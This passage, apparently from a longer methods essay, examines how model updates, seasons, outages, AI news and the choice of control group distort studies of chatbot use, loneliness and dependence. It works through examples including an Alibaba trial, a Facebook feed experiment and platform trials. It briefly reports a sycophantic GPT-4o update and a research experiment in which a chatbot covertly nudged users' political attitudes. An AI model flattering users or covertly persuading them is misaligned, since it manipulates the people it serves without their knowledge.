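Researchers tend to study the updates that caused an outcry, but *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compared Reddit posts before and after model releases in general. On average, the share of positive posts about the model was 0.9 percentage points higher after an OpenAI release, and the share of negative posts was 0.5 points lower. Individual releases varied much more. The share of negative posts rose by 16 points around the release of DeepSeek's R1, and GPT-5 met a backlash before opinion recovered with GPT-5.1. These figures describe what people thought of the models, not how lonely they were.

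*The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) examines routine updates by matching 210,840 Google Play reviews of Character.AI to the app version available when each was written. The average rating moved by about 0.3 stars out of five from one version to the next. Negative reviews contained only slightly more angry or sad language for versions with larger rating swings than for other versions. People complained mostly about filters, login problems, advertising and worse conversations.

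Chance alone could produce a swing of 0.3 stars if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 stars and each version has 50 reviews, because the difference between the two averages would then have a standard error of 0.3. Different people also review each version, so the average can fall without anyone changing their mind. And a provider can change the model on its servers without releasing a new version of the app, in which case this method would miss the change or attribute it to the wrong version.

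*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring well-being across many changes. They analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments around 19 events, including shutdowns, new restrictions and changes of model. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose immediately by 10 per cent, and the odds of suicidal expression by 11.5 per cent, though the second estimate is less certain. If 5 per cent of posts expressed anxiety before an event, about 5.5 per cent would afterwards. They found no clear average change in loneliness, but the immediate change in the odds of loneliness was 35 per cent greater when an event removed something users relied on to maintain the relationship.

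They counted most events only if users had visibly objected, so their averages are probably too high for updates in general. They also classed the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 as an event that left relationships intact, and many silent updates would presumably belong in that group too.

### How an update reaches a loneliness score

Suppose, as before, that everyone in a study started on the same date, so the researchers attribute any change after an update to the additional weeks of use. The direction of their error depends on how the update affected people.

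A change in the *content* of the answers can affect anyone, including people who never used the old version. If an update makes the chatbot warmer, it would probably lower loneliness, at least for a while, and raise dependence. Continued use would then look more comforting and more habit-forming than it is. A colder chatbot would bias the results the other way. The randomised comparison of warm and cold models by Kirk and colleagues tests the effect of content well, because their participants had no earlier version to miss.

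Losing a familiar character can hurt users even when the new model is just as kind. Users called GPT-4o's successors cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint and found that empathy had not changed. People can also experience an improvement as a loss. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people who imagined that their companion had become better at understanding language reported more mourning than people who imagined no change (21 points against 14). Those who imagined a more capable companion that was also in love with hundreds of other users reported 40 points.

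Grief of this kind would raise loneliness scores and make continued use look more harmful than it is. Its effect on measured dependence would vary with the questions, because participants might report more distress at the thought of losing the chatbot but less desire to talk to the new one. The timing of the surveys also matters, since Do and colleagues found that the jump in stress tended to fade over the following days.

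An update can also change how much people use a chatbot. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, either for two weeks or, in the control group, for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also saw more people in person. If participants in a multi-week experiment dislike an update and talk to the chatbot less, their loneliness may fall for the same reason, though presumably by less than after complete abstinence. Their dependence would probably fall too. The researchers would then mistake a benefit of using the chatbot less for a benefit of continued use.

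Some people use a chatbot more after an unwelcome change. According to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), users who believe a change is reversible can get stuck repeatedly trying to fix their companion. That would raise both scores.

Dropout can change a study's averages even when no participant's score changes. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes how people sometimes move their companions to another platform when an update makes the companions worse, and participants who do this may leave the study. Imagine 100 participants, of whom 20 are strongly attached and score 60 for loneliness, while the other 80 score 40. The average is 44. If half of the attached group leave after an update, the average of those who remain is 42.2, and loneliness appears to have fallen by nearly two points. Average dependence would fall in the same way. Following only the people who stay to the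 end avoids this error, but it leaves out those who reacted worst.

These effects can also offset one another. A colder model might make people lonelier because they grieve the old one, but less lonely because they use the chatbot less, so unchanged loneliness scores after an update don't show that the update was harmless.

### Why long-standing users may react more

Someone who has used a chatbot for a year may have prompts that work, a shared history and a settled idea of what the chatbot is like, while someone who starts the day after an update has nothing to compare it with. Among the posts Wu found that cited personalised support or a history of working together, 63 per cent also cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, which suggests that the practical and emotional sides of long use grow together.

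Zhao and colleagues offer the most direct numbers, although they studied the removal of AI rather than an update. Giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but their usual daily use time made no difference. De Freitas and colleagues found a similar pattern among people who felt that their companion had become someone else. Those who had invested more in it, judged by their subscription, mourned more.

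Neither result proves that time itself makes people more vulnerable. The account holders chose when to sign up, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways. Everyone in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues had held an account for at least a month, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a new user's second week differs from their sixth.

If the pattern does hold over a few weeks, it complicates the analysis, because an update's effect would depend on exposure time as well as on the date, as with a newly launched memory feature. An update in calendar week 6 reaches a participant who started in week 1 after five weeks of use, and one who started in week 5 after only one. Use before the study matters too, because a study of new users and a study of existing customers could reach opposite conclusions about the same release.

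### Updates as natural experiments

A model update that confounds one study can serve as a natural experiment in another, where researchers compare what happened before and after a change they didn't control. De Freitas and his team treated the Replika and GPT-5 updates this way. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) makes a looser comparison of this kind, noting that posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT began to rise in May 2024, shortly after GPT-4o came out.

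The comparison works only if nothing else that affects the outcome changed at the same time. But the launch of GPT-4o seems to have brought in new customers as well as a new model, since ChatGPT's mobile revenue jumped by 22 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to figures cited by Wu. More emotional posts could therefore reflect a warmer chatbot, different users, or both.

Researchers can check for some of these rival explanations. The Replika study's comparison with 2022 helps control for seasonal effects, and Do and colleagues used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for shifts in general mood. But neither method can account for events that affected only Replika users in the same week. The regulator's order was itself news, the company tightened age checks, and it may have adjusted its filters several more times afterwards.

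Even when nothing else happens that week, one update can contain several changes. In August 2025, ChatGPT users received a new model, lost an old one and lost the ability to choose between them. A before-and-after comparison measures only the combined effect of these changes. Losing the choice probably had its own effect, since the option to go back reduced mourning by 12 points in the experiment on imagined updates.

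A shorter window makes it more plausible that nothing else changed. Naito stopped after 48 hours because he believed OpenAI was adjusting GPT-5 without documenting it. But two days are too few to learn whether the sense of loss fades.

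## Which outside events and seasons shift the results?

An outside event or season can change the measured outcome, how much and in what ways people use AI, or how they respond to it. A dark winter may make participants lonelier whether or not they have a chatbot, and a school holiday may halve the time they spend on it. A ten-minute conversation may help someone more during a solitary Christmas than it would in March.

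Outside events are hardest to correct for when they change how strongly people respond to a chatbot. If winter makes everyone lonelier, researchers can measure the shift in people who have no chatbot, and if a holiday reduces use, they can see the drop in the usage logs. But suppose a week of conversations normally lowers loneliness by 2 points and lowers it by 4 during a holiday in week 6. If people have their usual number of conversations that week, researchers can't detect the difference from the logs or from the scores of people without a chatbot. They would see only that the AI group improved by an extra 2 points, which could equally result from six weeks of use.

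### Loneliness by season and by hour

Bu, Bone and Fancourt (2025), in *Will things feel better in the morning?*, analysed about 909,000 survey responses from 49,218 adults in England between March 2020 and March 2022. Depression, anxiety, happiness, life satisfaction, loneliness and the sense that life is worthwhile were all at their worst in winter and their best in summer. An eight-week chatbot study would therefore tend to record rising loneliness if it started in October and falling loneliness if it started in April, even if the chatbot had no effect.

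The size of the seasonal effect is less certain than its direction, because England spent most of the winter of 2020–21 in lockdown. The model adjusted for the year but not for the restrictions in force, so staying at home may explain some of the apparent effect of winter.

*Loneliness and mental burden among German medical students* found a similar pattern late in the pandemic, when 55.1 per cent of students were classed as lonely in a winter survey and 45.0 per cent in a summer one. Some of that gap may be due to differences in who answered, since the decline among students who took both surveys was not statistically significant. General distress rose over the same months, so a season can make one outcome look better and another look worse in the same people.

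The time of day when people answer also matters. Between early morning and midnight, anxiety and depression differed by up to 0.10 standard deviations and well-being by up to 0.15. Two weeks without AI changed loneliness by 0.10 in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. Researchers who move their surveys from morning to evening during an experiment could therefore create a trend about as large as the effect they are looking for. Loneliness varied less over the day than the other measures and did not differ between days of the week.

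### Terms, weekends and exams

Chatbot use follows the school calendar closely. According to OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026), Americans send ChatGPT more than 460 million messages a week about homework and classwork at the peak of the school year, and more than 180 million in the summer. That is a fall of about 60 per cent, although the fall from an average school week would be smaller.

Futurism reported an even sharper change in data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Use of OpenAI's models there averaged 79.6 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day in May 2025 and 36.7 billion in June. TechRadar noted that use was back to about 78 billion on 18 September, after schools had reopened. These figures are weaker evidence about students, because OpenRouter mainly serves software developers and the loss of one large customer could also cause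 a drop.

AI use can rise or fall on weekends. Activity on Syntea, a university's AI tutor, is highest on Tuesdays and lowest on Sundays, according to *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026). But homework messages to ChatGPT increase on Sunday evenings, before the school week begins.

Exams produce the steepest peaks. *Chatbot Conversations in Physics Education* describes a course chatbot that received 92 requests on 26 September 2024, the day of the first exam, up from peaks of 16 and 19 earlier that month. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) found peaks before midterms and finals and a dip during the autumn break.

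Students also use chatbots differently near assessments. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) found some change in behaviour at those times in all four courses where the chatbot was optional, and messages in those courses clustered at the end of the semester. Students spread their use more evenly in a fifth course, which built AI into the weekly work. Researchers can get a similar effect by requiring a fixed amount of use, as Kirk and colleagues did with one session every weekday. But researchers who do this learn less about how people use AI by choice, and they still don't control what participants want to talk about in exam week.

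Use may rise above its old level after a break. In *Interacting with Alexa* (2026), a nine-month case study of voice assistant use in Down syndrome, the device was off throughout August 2025, and use peaked in September. A single case can't show why, but researchers who resume a study after a holiday might mistake such a rebound for growing attachment.

### Bans and outages

Some events cut off access. An order from Italy's data protection authority kept ChatGPT offline in the country from 31 March to 28 April 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that the productivity of software developers in Italy fell by 8.7 per cent immediately afterwards.

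Some Italians got round the ban with tools that hid their location, so the estimate averages over people who lost ChatGPT and people who kept it. If those who kept it were unaffected,

measured effect = effect on those cut off × share of users cut off

If a third of the developers had got round the ban, the loss among the rest would have been about 13 per cent. Even the rest could still use other AI tools. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that the ban did not affect GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. *Beyond Code* also cites an earlier study of the ban that found no significant overall effect, so the 8.7 per cent estimate is far from settled.

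Outages are shorter and come without warning. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6 per cent lower during eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023, according to SMU, the Singapore university where they did the work.

One such interruption would barely affect the answers to a weekly questionnaire, but they have become common. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that the network-testing company Ookla counted the days on which users of four AI apps filed more than ten times the usual number of problem reports. The total rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. At that rate, an eight-week study of Claude users would include about 24 such days. The measure probably exaggerates the decline in reliability, since an app that gains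 users also gains people who report problems.

### The same tool at a different time

Direct evidence that people respond differently to AI on different dates is scarcer. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) found that, over four weeks, programmers accepted 23.5 per cent of Copilot's suggestions at weekends and 21.2 per cent during weekday working hours.

The day itself had little effect. People who normally coded only on weekdays accepted fewer suggestions when they worked at a weekend, which suggests that the weekend average was higher because different people were working. Being outside their usual routine changed how individuals responded, and a public holiday disrupts most participants' routines at once.

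### A holiday in the middle of the Alibaba trial

A trial at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba shows how these effects can overlap. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 5,940 fairly new agents who answered customers of the shopping site Taobao by text chat. Alibaba randomly chose 2,895 of them to get an AI assistant that suggested what each customer's problem was and how to solve it. These agents had the assistant from 23 January to 19 February 2024, after four weeks in which no agent had it.

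The Lunar New Year fell on 10 February, and the public holiday lasted until 17 February. Ni and colleagues do not mention the holiday. Agents with the assistant handled 717,650 chats in the four weeks before they received it and 543,651 in the four weeks after, a fall of 24 per cent. Based on the paper's totals, chats also fell by about 18 per cent among the control agents. Meanwhile, the number of chats an agent handled at once seems to have risen from about 2.5 to about 3. These changes would make sense if many agents took leave and the rest covered for them, though a shared holiday would not by itself explain why chats fell further among agents with the assistant.

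A before-and-after comparison would have been badly wrong about what the assistant did:

| Measure | Change in the AI group from before to during | Estimated effect, using the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a chat | 26.6 seconds shorter | 5.7 seconds shorter |
| Time to identify the problem | 2.6 seconds shorter | 3.2 seconds shorter |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | 0.11 higher | 0.042 higher |

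The two columns weight the chats differently, so the gaps between them are approximate, but nearly four-fifths of the apparent reduction in chat length had a cause other than the AI. The holiday may have contributed, and so may experience, since the average agent had been in the job for only four months and was presumably still getting faster. The simple comparison can also understate the AI's effect, as it does with how much the assistant sped up diagnosis.

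The holiday does not bias the estimates in the right-hand column because the treatment and control groups both worked through it. The analysis also includes a separate term for each day, which accounts for anything that affected all agents equally on that date. The trial therefore gives a sound estimate of the effect of access to the assistant in those four weeks.

It is less clear whether the assistant would have had the same effect in an ordinary month. In a survey five months later, 66.9 per cent of agents said they tended to follow its suggestions at peak hours or when the workload was high. In the chat records, however, use was slightly lower, by 0.6 percentage points for each extra chat an agent was handling. A change in workload could therefore have made the assistant more or less useful.

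Comparison with the control group also cannot show why use of the assistant rose over the four weeks. Ni and colleagues consider the rise consistent with agents becoming familiar with the tool. But every agent received it on the same day, and the holiday came in the third and fourth weeks, so agents were most familiar with the tool when they were also working under holiday conditions. The control agents had no assistant, so their data cannot show how the holiday alone would have changed its use.

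### When the news is about AI

A news story about AI can affect people who use it without affecting those who don't. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon for classified work after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports figures from the app-data company Sensor Tower. Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the Friday, and 13 per cent fewer of them used the app. Downloads of Claude rose by 51 per cent that Saturday. By Monday, Claude was the most popular app across all US phones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

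The 13 per cent fall probably includes an ordinary weekend dip, because the number of daily users was only 2 per cent lower than in the previous week. Most people evidently kept using the product, but a small group of offended participants could still shift a study's averages, just as they could after an unpopular update.

In an experiment that compared ChatGPT users with people who used no AI, both groups would have read the same news, but only the ChatGPT users could have lost faith in a chatbot they were using. Their loss of faith would appear as an effect of using ChatGPT. Some of the people without AI might also have installed Claude out of curiosity. The difference between the groups would then shrink in the same way as the estimates from Italy. If a fifth of the control group took up a chatbot with the same effect, a true effect of 0.10 standard deviations would appear as 0.08.

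Reports of harm linked to chatbots, and lawsuits over it, could have similar effects. Someone who reads such a report might confide in their chatbot less. Or they might worry more about their own dependence and score higher on a questionnaire about it without having changed their behaviour. A major launch can have the opposite effect by drawing curious people in the control group to try a chatbot, in the same week that it changes the model.

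### An eight-week study in autumn 2026

Suppose that a team had enrolled all its American participants on Monday 28 September 2026 and followed them until Sunday 22 November. The study would have met these events:

| Exposure week | Date | Event | What it could shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 September | News that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Trust in ChatGPT |
| 4 | 1 November | Clocks go back | Mood, time of use |
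| 5 | 3 November | US midterm elections | Political views, mood, topics of conversation |
| 5 | 5 November | Nasdaq share index falls 5.5 per cent | Views on the economy and on AI |
| 6–7 | 11–17 November | Technology outages | Access, mood, trust in AI |
| 7 | 18 November | Public statement against Anthropic | Trust in Claude |

Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the model after internal safety tests, so participants would have begun a study of ChatGPT on a day when its safety was in the news. The Next Web reported that shares fell after worries about spending on AI. The signatories of the 18 November statement, which the Center for AI Safety organised, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

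The outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence that the failures were connected, and that Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. But participants could still have blamed AI, and that belief would affect a measure of trust.

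Five of the six events fall in the second half of the study, when the days are also getting shorter. If several events pushed scores the same way, the change would look like an effect that appears after a month of use. If the study had started a week later, it would also have included Thanksgiving.

### Measuring a shock that falls during a survey

Political scientists can estimate the effect of an event that interrupts a survey by comparing people who happened to answer just before it with people who answered just after. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design* (2020), set out the assumptions under which that difference is the effect of the event.

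The event must be a surprise, because people who expect it may change their views in advance. The people who answered before and after it must be comparable, as if chance had decided when each of them responded. Nothing else that affects the outcome can change at the same time, and those who answered afterwards must have been exposed to the event.

The outages meet the requirement of surprise, but the midterm elections don't, since everyone knew the date and the campaign had been running for months. The outages began on Wednesday 11 November, so if the team sent out its weekly questionnaire on Monday 9 November, it could compare answers from Monday and Tuesday with answers from Thursday onwards. But that Wednesday was also Veterans Day, a public holiday. The outages also lasted a week and affected some people far more than others, so the comparison would average over people with very different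 experiences.

People who answer a questionnaire right away may also differ from those who need a reminder. *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference?*, a thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, examines a similar problem in surveys that move from place to place. If interviewers reach one region before an event and another after it, the comparison mixes the effect of the event with differences between the regions, even if no one expected the event.

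Researchers can test the method by applying it to dates when nothing happened. At the conventional 5 per cent threshold, it should find an effect on about one such date in twenty. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports more than 45 million of these placebo tests on surveys from 40 countries, and the usual analysis gave false positives more than twice that often. A team that searched a list of autumn events for significant differences would probably find some that the events did not cause.

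Unlike a one-off survey, a multi-week experiment has earlier scores for the same people. Bargsted (2025), in *The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design*, proposes combining the method with such repeated measurements. The team could compare how much early and late responders' scores had changed since the previous week, which removes any lasting difference between the two groups. Both groups have also been in the study for almost the same length of time, so exposure time hardly affects the comparison.

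Using each participant's change since the previous week can make estimates considerably more precise. Bu and colleagues found that about 80 per cent of the variation in loneliness lay between people and 20 per cent within the same person over time. If 500 participants answered before the event and 500 after, the team would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.18 standard deviations with single scores, or 0.11 with weekly changes. Even the smaller effect is about three times the persuasion effect in Kalla's experiment, so a shock could distort a study and still be too small for this method to detect.

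To learn whether an event changed how people respond to AI, the team would have to estimate the event's effect separately in the AI group and the control group, then compare the two. Splitting the same 1,000 people equally between the groups doubles the smallest effect the team could reliably detect, to 0.22 standard deviations.

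## What does a concurrent control group remove, and what does it leave?

A concurrent control group is a comparison group that researchers randomise and measure over the same dates as the treatment group. Subtracting one group's average from the other's removes any effect that was the same in both groups.

To see what remains, split the calendar effect *g*(*t*) into two parts. Let *e*(*t*) be the effect of events that reach everyone, such as a holiday, and let *u*(*t*) be the effect of changes that reach people only through the chatbot, such as an update. If everyone started in calendar week *c*, the average changes by exposure week *s* are:

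AI users: *f*(*s*) + *e*(*c* + *s*) + *u*(*c* + *s*)

Controls: *e*(*c* + *s*)

Difference: *f*(*s*) + *u*(*c* + *s*)

Subtracting the control group's change removes the effect of the holiday but not that of the update, which researchers still can't separate from the effect of use when everyone starts on the same date. Subtraction also removes changes that would have happened to both groups on any dates, such as the recovery of people who volunteered at a low point.

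Suppose again that use adds 0.5 points a week for eight weeks, but to a loneliness score, since people without a chatbot can't rate their dependence on it. Something then happens in week 5 that lasts until the end:

| From week 5 on | Points added to AI users | Points added to controls | Points left in the difference | Slope of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
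| Holiday that affects both groups equally | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Holiday that affects AI users more | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Update | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.00 |

Each point left in the difference adds 10/60, or a sixth of a point, to the slope. The update therefore doubles the slope, as it did in the earlier example without a control group.

In the last row, the AI users are 7 points lonelier than the controls by week 8, which is still a sound estimate of what this chatbot, with its update, did to them by that date. It would be a mistake to conclude that loneliness rises by a point for each week of use. A concurrent control group can show that giving people an AI system changed them, but it can't by itself show that the effect grew because they had used it for longer.

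### What the two groups share

Researchers can choose among several kinds of control group, and the choice determines which disturbances cancel.

| | No AI | Delayed access | Brief abstention | Active control on the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the control group does | Goes without AI | Waits, then gets the AI | Gives up AI for a day, then resumes | Uses the AI without the feature under test |
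| Are seasons, exams and general news shared? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are updates and outages shared? | No | Not during the wait | No, they reach only the controls | Yes |
| Is news about AI shared? | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| What the difference measures | Effect of using AI | Effect of having AI now and not later | Effect of giving AI up | Effect of the feature |

"Shared" means that the disturbance reaches both groups, but it cancels only if it also affects them equally.

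Giving the control group delayed access to the chatbot makes recruitment easier, because everyone gets to use it eventually. But the comparison with people who have no AI ends when the waiting group gets access, and that group may receive a newer version than the first group started with.

An active control protects best against model updates, but it shows only how the effects of the two conditions differ. If both groups talk to a chatbot for eight weeks and become lonelier by the same amount, the difference between them is zero, even if the chatbot caused the change.

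The two groups in such a study also need the same app, because the software around a model can matter as much as the model. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Gong, Liggett, Ma and colleagues at Microsoft describe a test that kept the model fixed and changed only whether suggestions a programmer had ignored could reappear. People dismissed 22 per cent fewer suggestions when ignored ones could not reappear.

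### Two weeks without ChatGPT

In the abstention experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the participants were Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to stop for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to stop for two weeks and 319, the control group, to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites. The control group stopped for a day rather than not at all partly to discourage participants from giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

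The gap in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.028) persisted after the experiment ended. Two weeks later, when everyone was free to use AI again, it was 0.164 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey (p = 0.016). There was no significant effect on participants' emotional state or on broader measures of well-being.

Participants also answered short daily questionnaires about their social lives. On average, the two-week group interacted with 0.153 standard deviations more people each day, and this gap widened by 0.014 a day. The gap in time spent socialising widened by 0.024 a day, although the average gap of 0.130 was not statistically significant. Over two weeks, those daily increases add up to about 0.2 standard deviations for the number of people and 0.3 for time spent socialising.

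The gap between the groups may have widened because the benefits of giving up AI accumulated, as people gradually spent more of the freed time with other people. A change in ChatGPT could in principle have produced the same pattern. The controls went back to ChatGPT after a day, so an update would have reached them but not the abstainers. If the update made ChatGPT more absorbing, the controls would have seen less of other people, and the gap would have widened even if each extra day of abstention made no difference.

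Such an update could explain the trend in time spent socialising only if it had a large effect. If it arrived halfway through the two weeks, it would have had to widen the gap between the groups suddenly by about 0.22 standard deviations. Since the gap averaged 0.13, it would have been about 0.02 before the update and 0.24 after it. ChatGPT would have had to go suddenly from hardly affecting how much people socialised to affecting it a good deal. That seems unlikely among people who mostly used it for productivity, so a gradual effect of abstention is the better explanation.

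The dates offer another check. Zhao and colleagues ran the experiment in two waves, and their survey schedule puts the abstention periods at roughly 12–26 May and 8–22 June 2026. An update in mid-June could not have widened the gap in May. If the gap widened at the same rate in both waves, an update would be an even less likely cause. However, the first wave had only 105 people, so the estimate of its trend would be imprecise.

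A model update is less likely to explain the follow-up result, because both groups could use the same ChatGPT by then. An update could still have affected the groups differently, since the people who had abstained for two weeks reported using AI less than the controls did.

Dropout may be a more serious weakness than updates. About 86 per cent of the two-week group completed the final survey, but only 74 per cent of the controls did, perhaps because the controls could earn a bonus of $5.71 and the two-week group could earn $80. Random assignment can't keep the groups comparable if different kinds of people drop out of each. Zhao and colleagues used a statistical method that allows for missing answers, but it relies on the data they collected to account for who left.

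### When the comparison group's product changes

Facebook changed the product that a control group was using during an experiment. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned some consenting users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. The control group kept the usual feed, ordered by an algorithm. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, spanning the US presidential election. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

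During those months, Meta, then called Facebook, made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argued that the control group had therefore not received Facebook's normal feed. Using another Meta dataset, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent after the election.

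From election day, 3 November, the experiment had 51 of its 91 days left. If the emergency changes reduced untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24 per cent on those days and did not affect the chronological feed, a rough calculation suggests that the normal algorithm would have shown about 32 per cent less of this content than the chronological feed, rather than 41 per cent less.

The true correction could be larger or smaller, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the 24 per cent figure comes from a before-and-after comparison with no control group. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge in election misinformation may have affected that figure.

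Guess and colleagues replied in a letter published by *Science*. They had already conceded in their article that another ranking algorithm might have produced different results. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

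The original comparison remains valid for the two feeds people saw. It doesn't support a general conclusion about Facebook's algorithm, because the control group used an emergency version for about half the experiment. Random assignment and matching dates could not prevent this. An AI study in which the controls keep using a commercial chatbot could have the same problem, and the researchers might never learn of it. Guess and colleagues registered their plans in advance, but as Bagchi and colleagues point out, platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. The dates and exact effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public.

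### An unmodified chatbot as the control

The eight-week persuasion experiment by Kalla, Velez and Nikolovski used an active control. It randomly assigned people to three groups: one used a covertly persuasive chatbot, one used an unmodified chatbot, and one used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. That conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion (0.034).

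Comparison with the unmodified chatbot removes more than the effect of economic news from the small estimate. Any general effect of talking to a chatbot for two months, or of answering repeated questions about politics, also reached all the groups. If the covert and unmodified chatbots ran on the same underlying model, an update that made the model lean slightly left or right would have reached both, and its effect would have cancelled out as long as it moved their users equally. A control group without AI would not have removed the effect of such an update, which could easily be larger than 0.034.

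The attitude questions detected a shift of 0.36 in the open conversation, so insensitive questions can't explain the tiny effect of covert persuasion.

Some disturbances would remain even with this design. The covert chatbot argued only when the policy came up. If a burst of news about the policy had led participants to ask about it more often, those with the covert chatbot would have received more counter-arguments, while those with the unmodified chatbot would still have received none. The resulting difference would be a real effect of covert persuasion, but a larger one than in a month with little such news.

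An update could also change how well the model carries out the persuasion. If a new version refused to argue covertly from week 5 of an eight-week experiment, the difference between the groups would reflect only four weeks of persuasion. Keeping the model fixed, where possible, would prevent this.

### Controls from an earlier date

Recruiting a new control group is expensive, so researchers may want to reuse an old one. If a team compared chatbot users in the autumn with people it had followed without AI in the spring, the result would include any differences between the two seasons as well as any effect of the chatbot.

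Medical statisticians have studied a milder form of this problem in *platform trials*, which test several treatments against a shared control group and can add new treatments along the way. When a treatment joins late, patients randomised to the control group from then on are its *concurrent controls*, and those randomised earlier are its *non-concurrent controls*. *Statistical modeling to adjust for time trends in adaptive platform trials* (2024) explains that using non-concurrent controls can bias the estimated effect and produce too many false positives if outcomes change over time.

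Imagine a chatbot study that tests feature A from the start and adds feature B halfway through. An update at that moment raises everyone's loneliness by 3 points. Feature A adds 2 points and feature B does nothing:

| Average loneliness | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified chatbot | 40 | 43 |
| Feature A | 42 | 45 |
| Feature B | – | 43 |

Comparing feature B with only the second-half controls gives the correct effect, zero. If the researchers instead pool equal numbers of controls from both halves, the control average is 41.5 and feature B appears to add 1.5 points.

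Statistical adjustment can sometimes make the earlier controls usable. In *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls*, Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2024) describe a regression that divides the trial into periods, starting a new one whenever a treatment joins or leaves, and estimates a time effect for each. In the example, the controls and the users of feature A both rise by 3 points from the first half to the second. The regression attributes those 3 points to the date and correctly estimates that feature B has no effect.

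The regression model assumes that the time effect is constant within each period, adds to the treatment effect, and is the same for every group. An update to an AI system could easily break the last assumption, because it may interact with the feature under test. Suppose the update raises the scores of feature A's users by 5 points, to 47, but still raises everyone else's by 3. With groups of equal size, the regression's predicted score for the second-half controls is then 43.5, and feature B appears to reduce loneliness by half a point. This estimate is wrong, since feature B has no effect, and the error arises only because the update changed feature A.

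In return for this risk, the researchers get a more precise estimate of feature B's effect: with equal group sizes, the adjusted analysis gives a variance one-eighth smaller than an analysis that uses only concurrent controls. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* (2021) concludes that such gains can outweigh the potential bias, especially in small samples. Accepting the risk may often be reasonable in medicine, where a gradual change in the kind of patients who enrol might affect every group alike, but it is harder to justify in a chatbot study, where an unannounced update may affect one feature much more than another.

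Bofill Roig and colleagues also describe the Bayesian Time Machine, which smooths the time effect on the assumption that each change resembles the one before it. It should suit a slow drift better than the abrupt steps that Vasilyev recorded in consumer chatbots. Another method gives earlier controls less weight when control results vary more between periods.

*On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (2025) shows that an early look at one treatment's data (an interim analysis) can bias the estimate for another treatment that joins later. If the researchers keep feature A only when its early results look strong, those results will tend to be too high by chance. Feature A's scores then rise less between the halves than they should, so the regression underestimates the time effect and overestimates how much feature B raises scores.

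Software companies face the same problem when they improve a product in stages. In two phases, Gong and colleagues replaced the three models that GitHub Copilot used to suggest code edits, testing each new version against the system then in use. Their randomised tests lasted between 5 and 14 days, mostly at least a week to reduce the effect of differences between days of the week. Compared with each phase's control group, suggestions appeared 6.77 per cent sooner in the first phase and 11.00 per cent sooner in the second.

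Gong and colleagues decline to combine results by multiplying them, which here would give a total improvement of 17 per cent (0.9323 × 0.89 = 0.83). The two tests had different control groups, dates and users, and the team merged 113 changes to the surrounding editor software while it developed the models. They tested 24 candidate models and warn against comparing candidates from different experiments, even when the control system was nominally the same. They would have to run the final system and the original at the same time to know how the two compare.

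### Keeping the groups balanced by date

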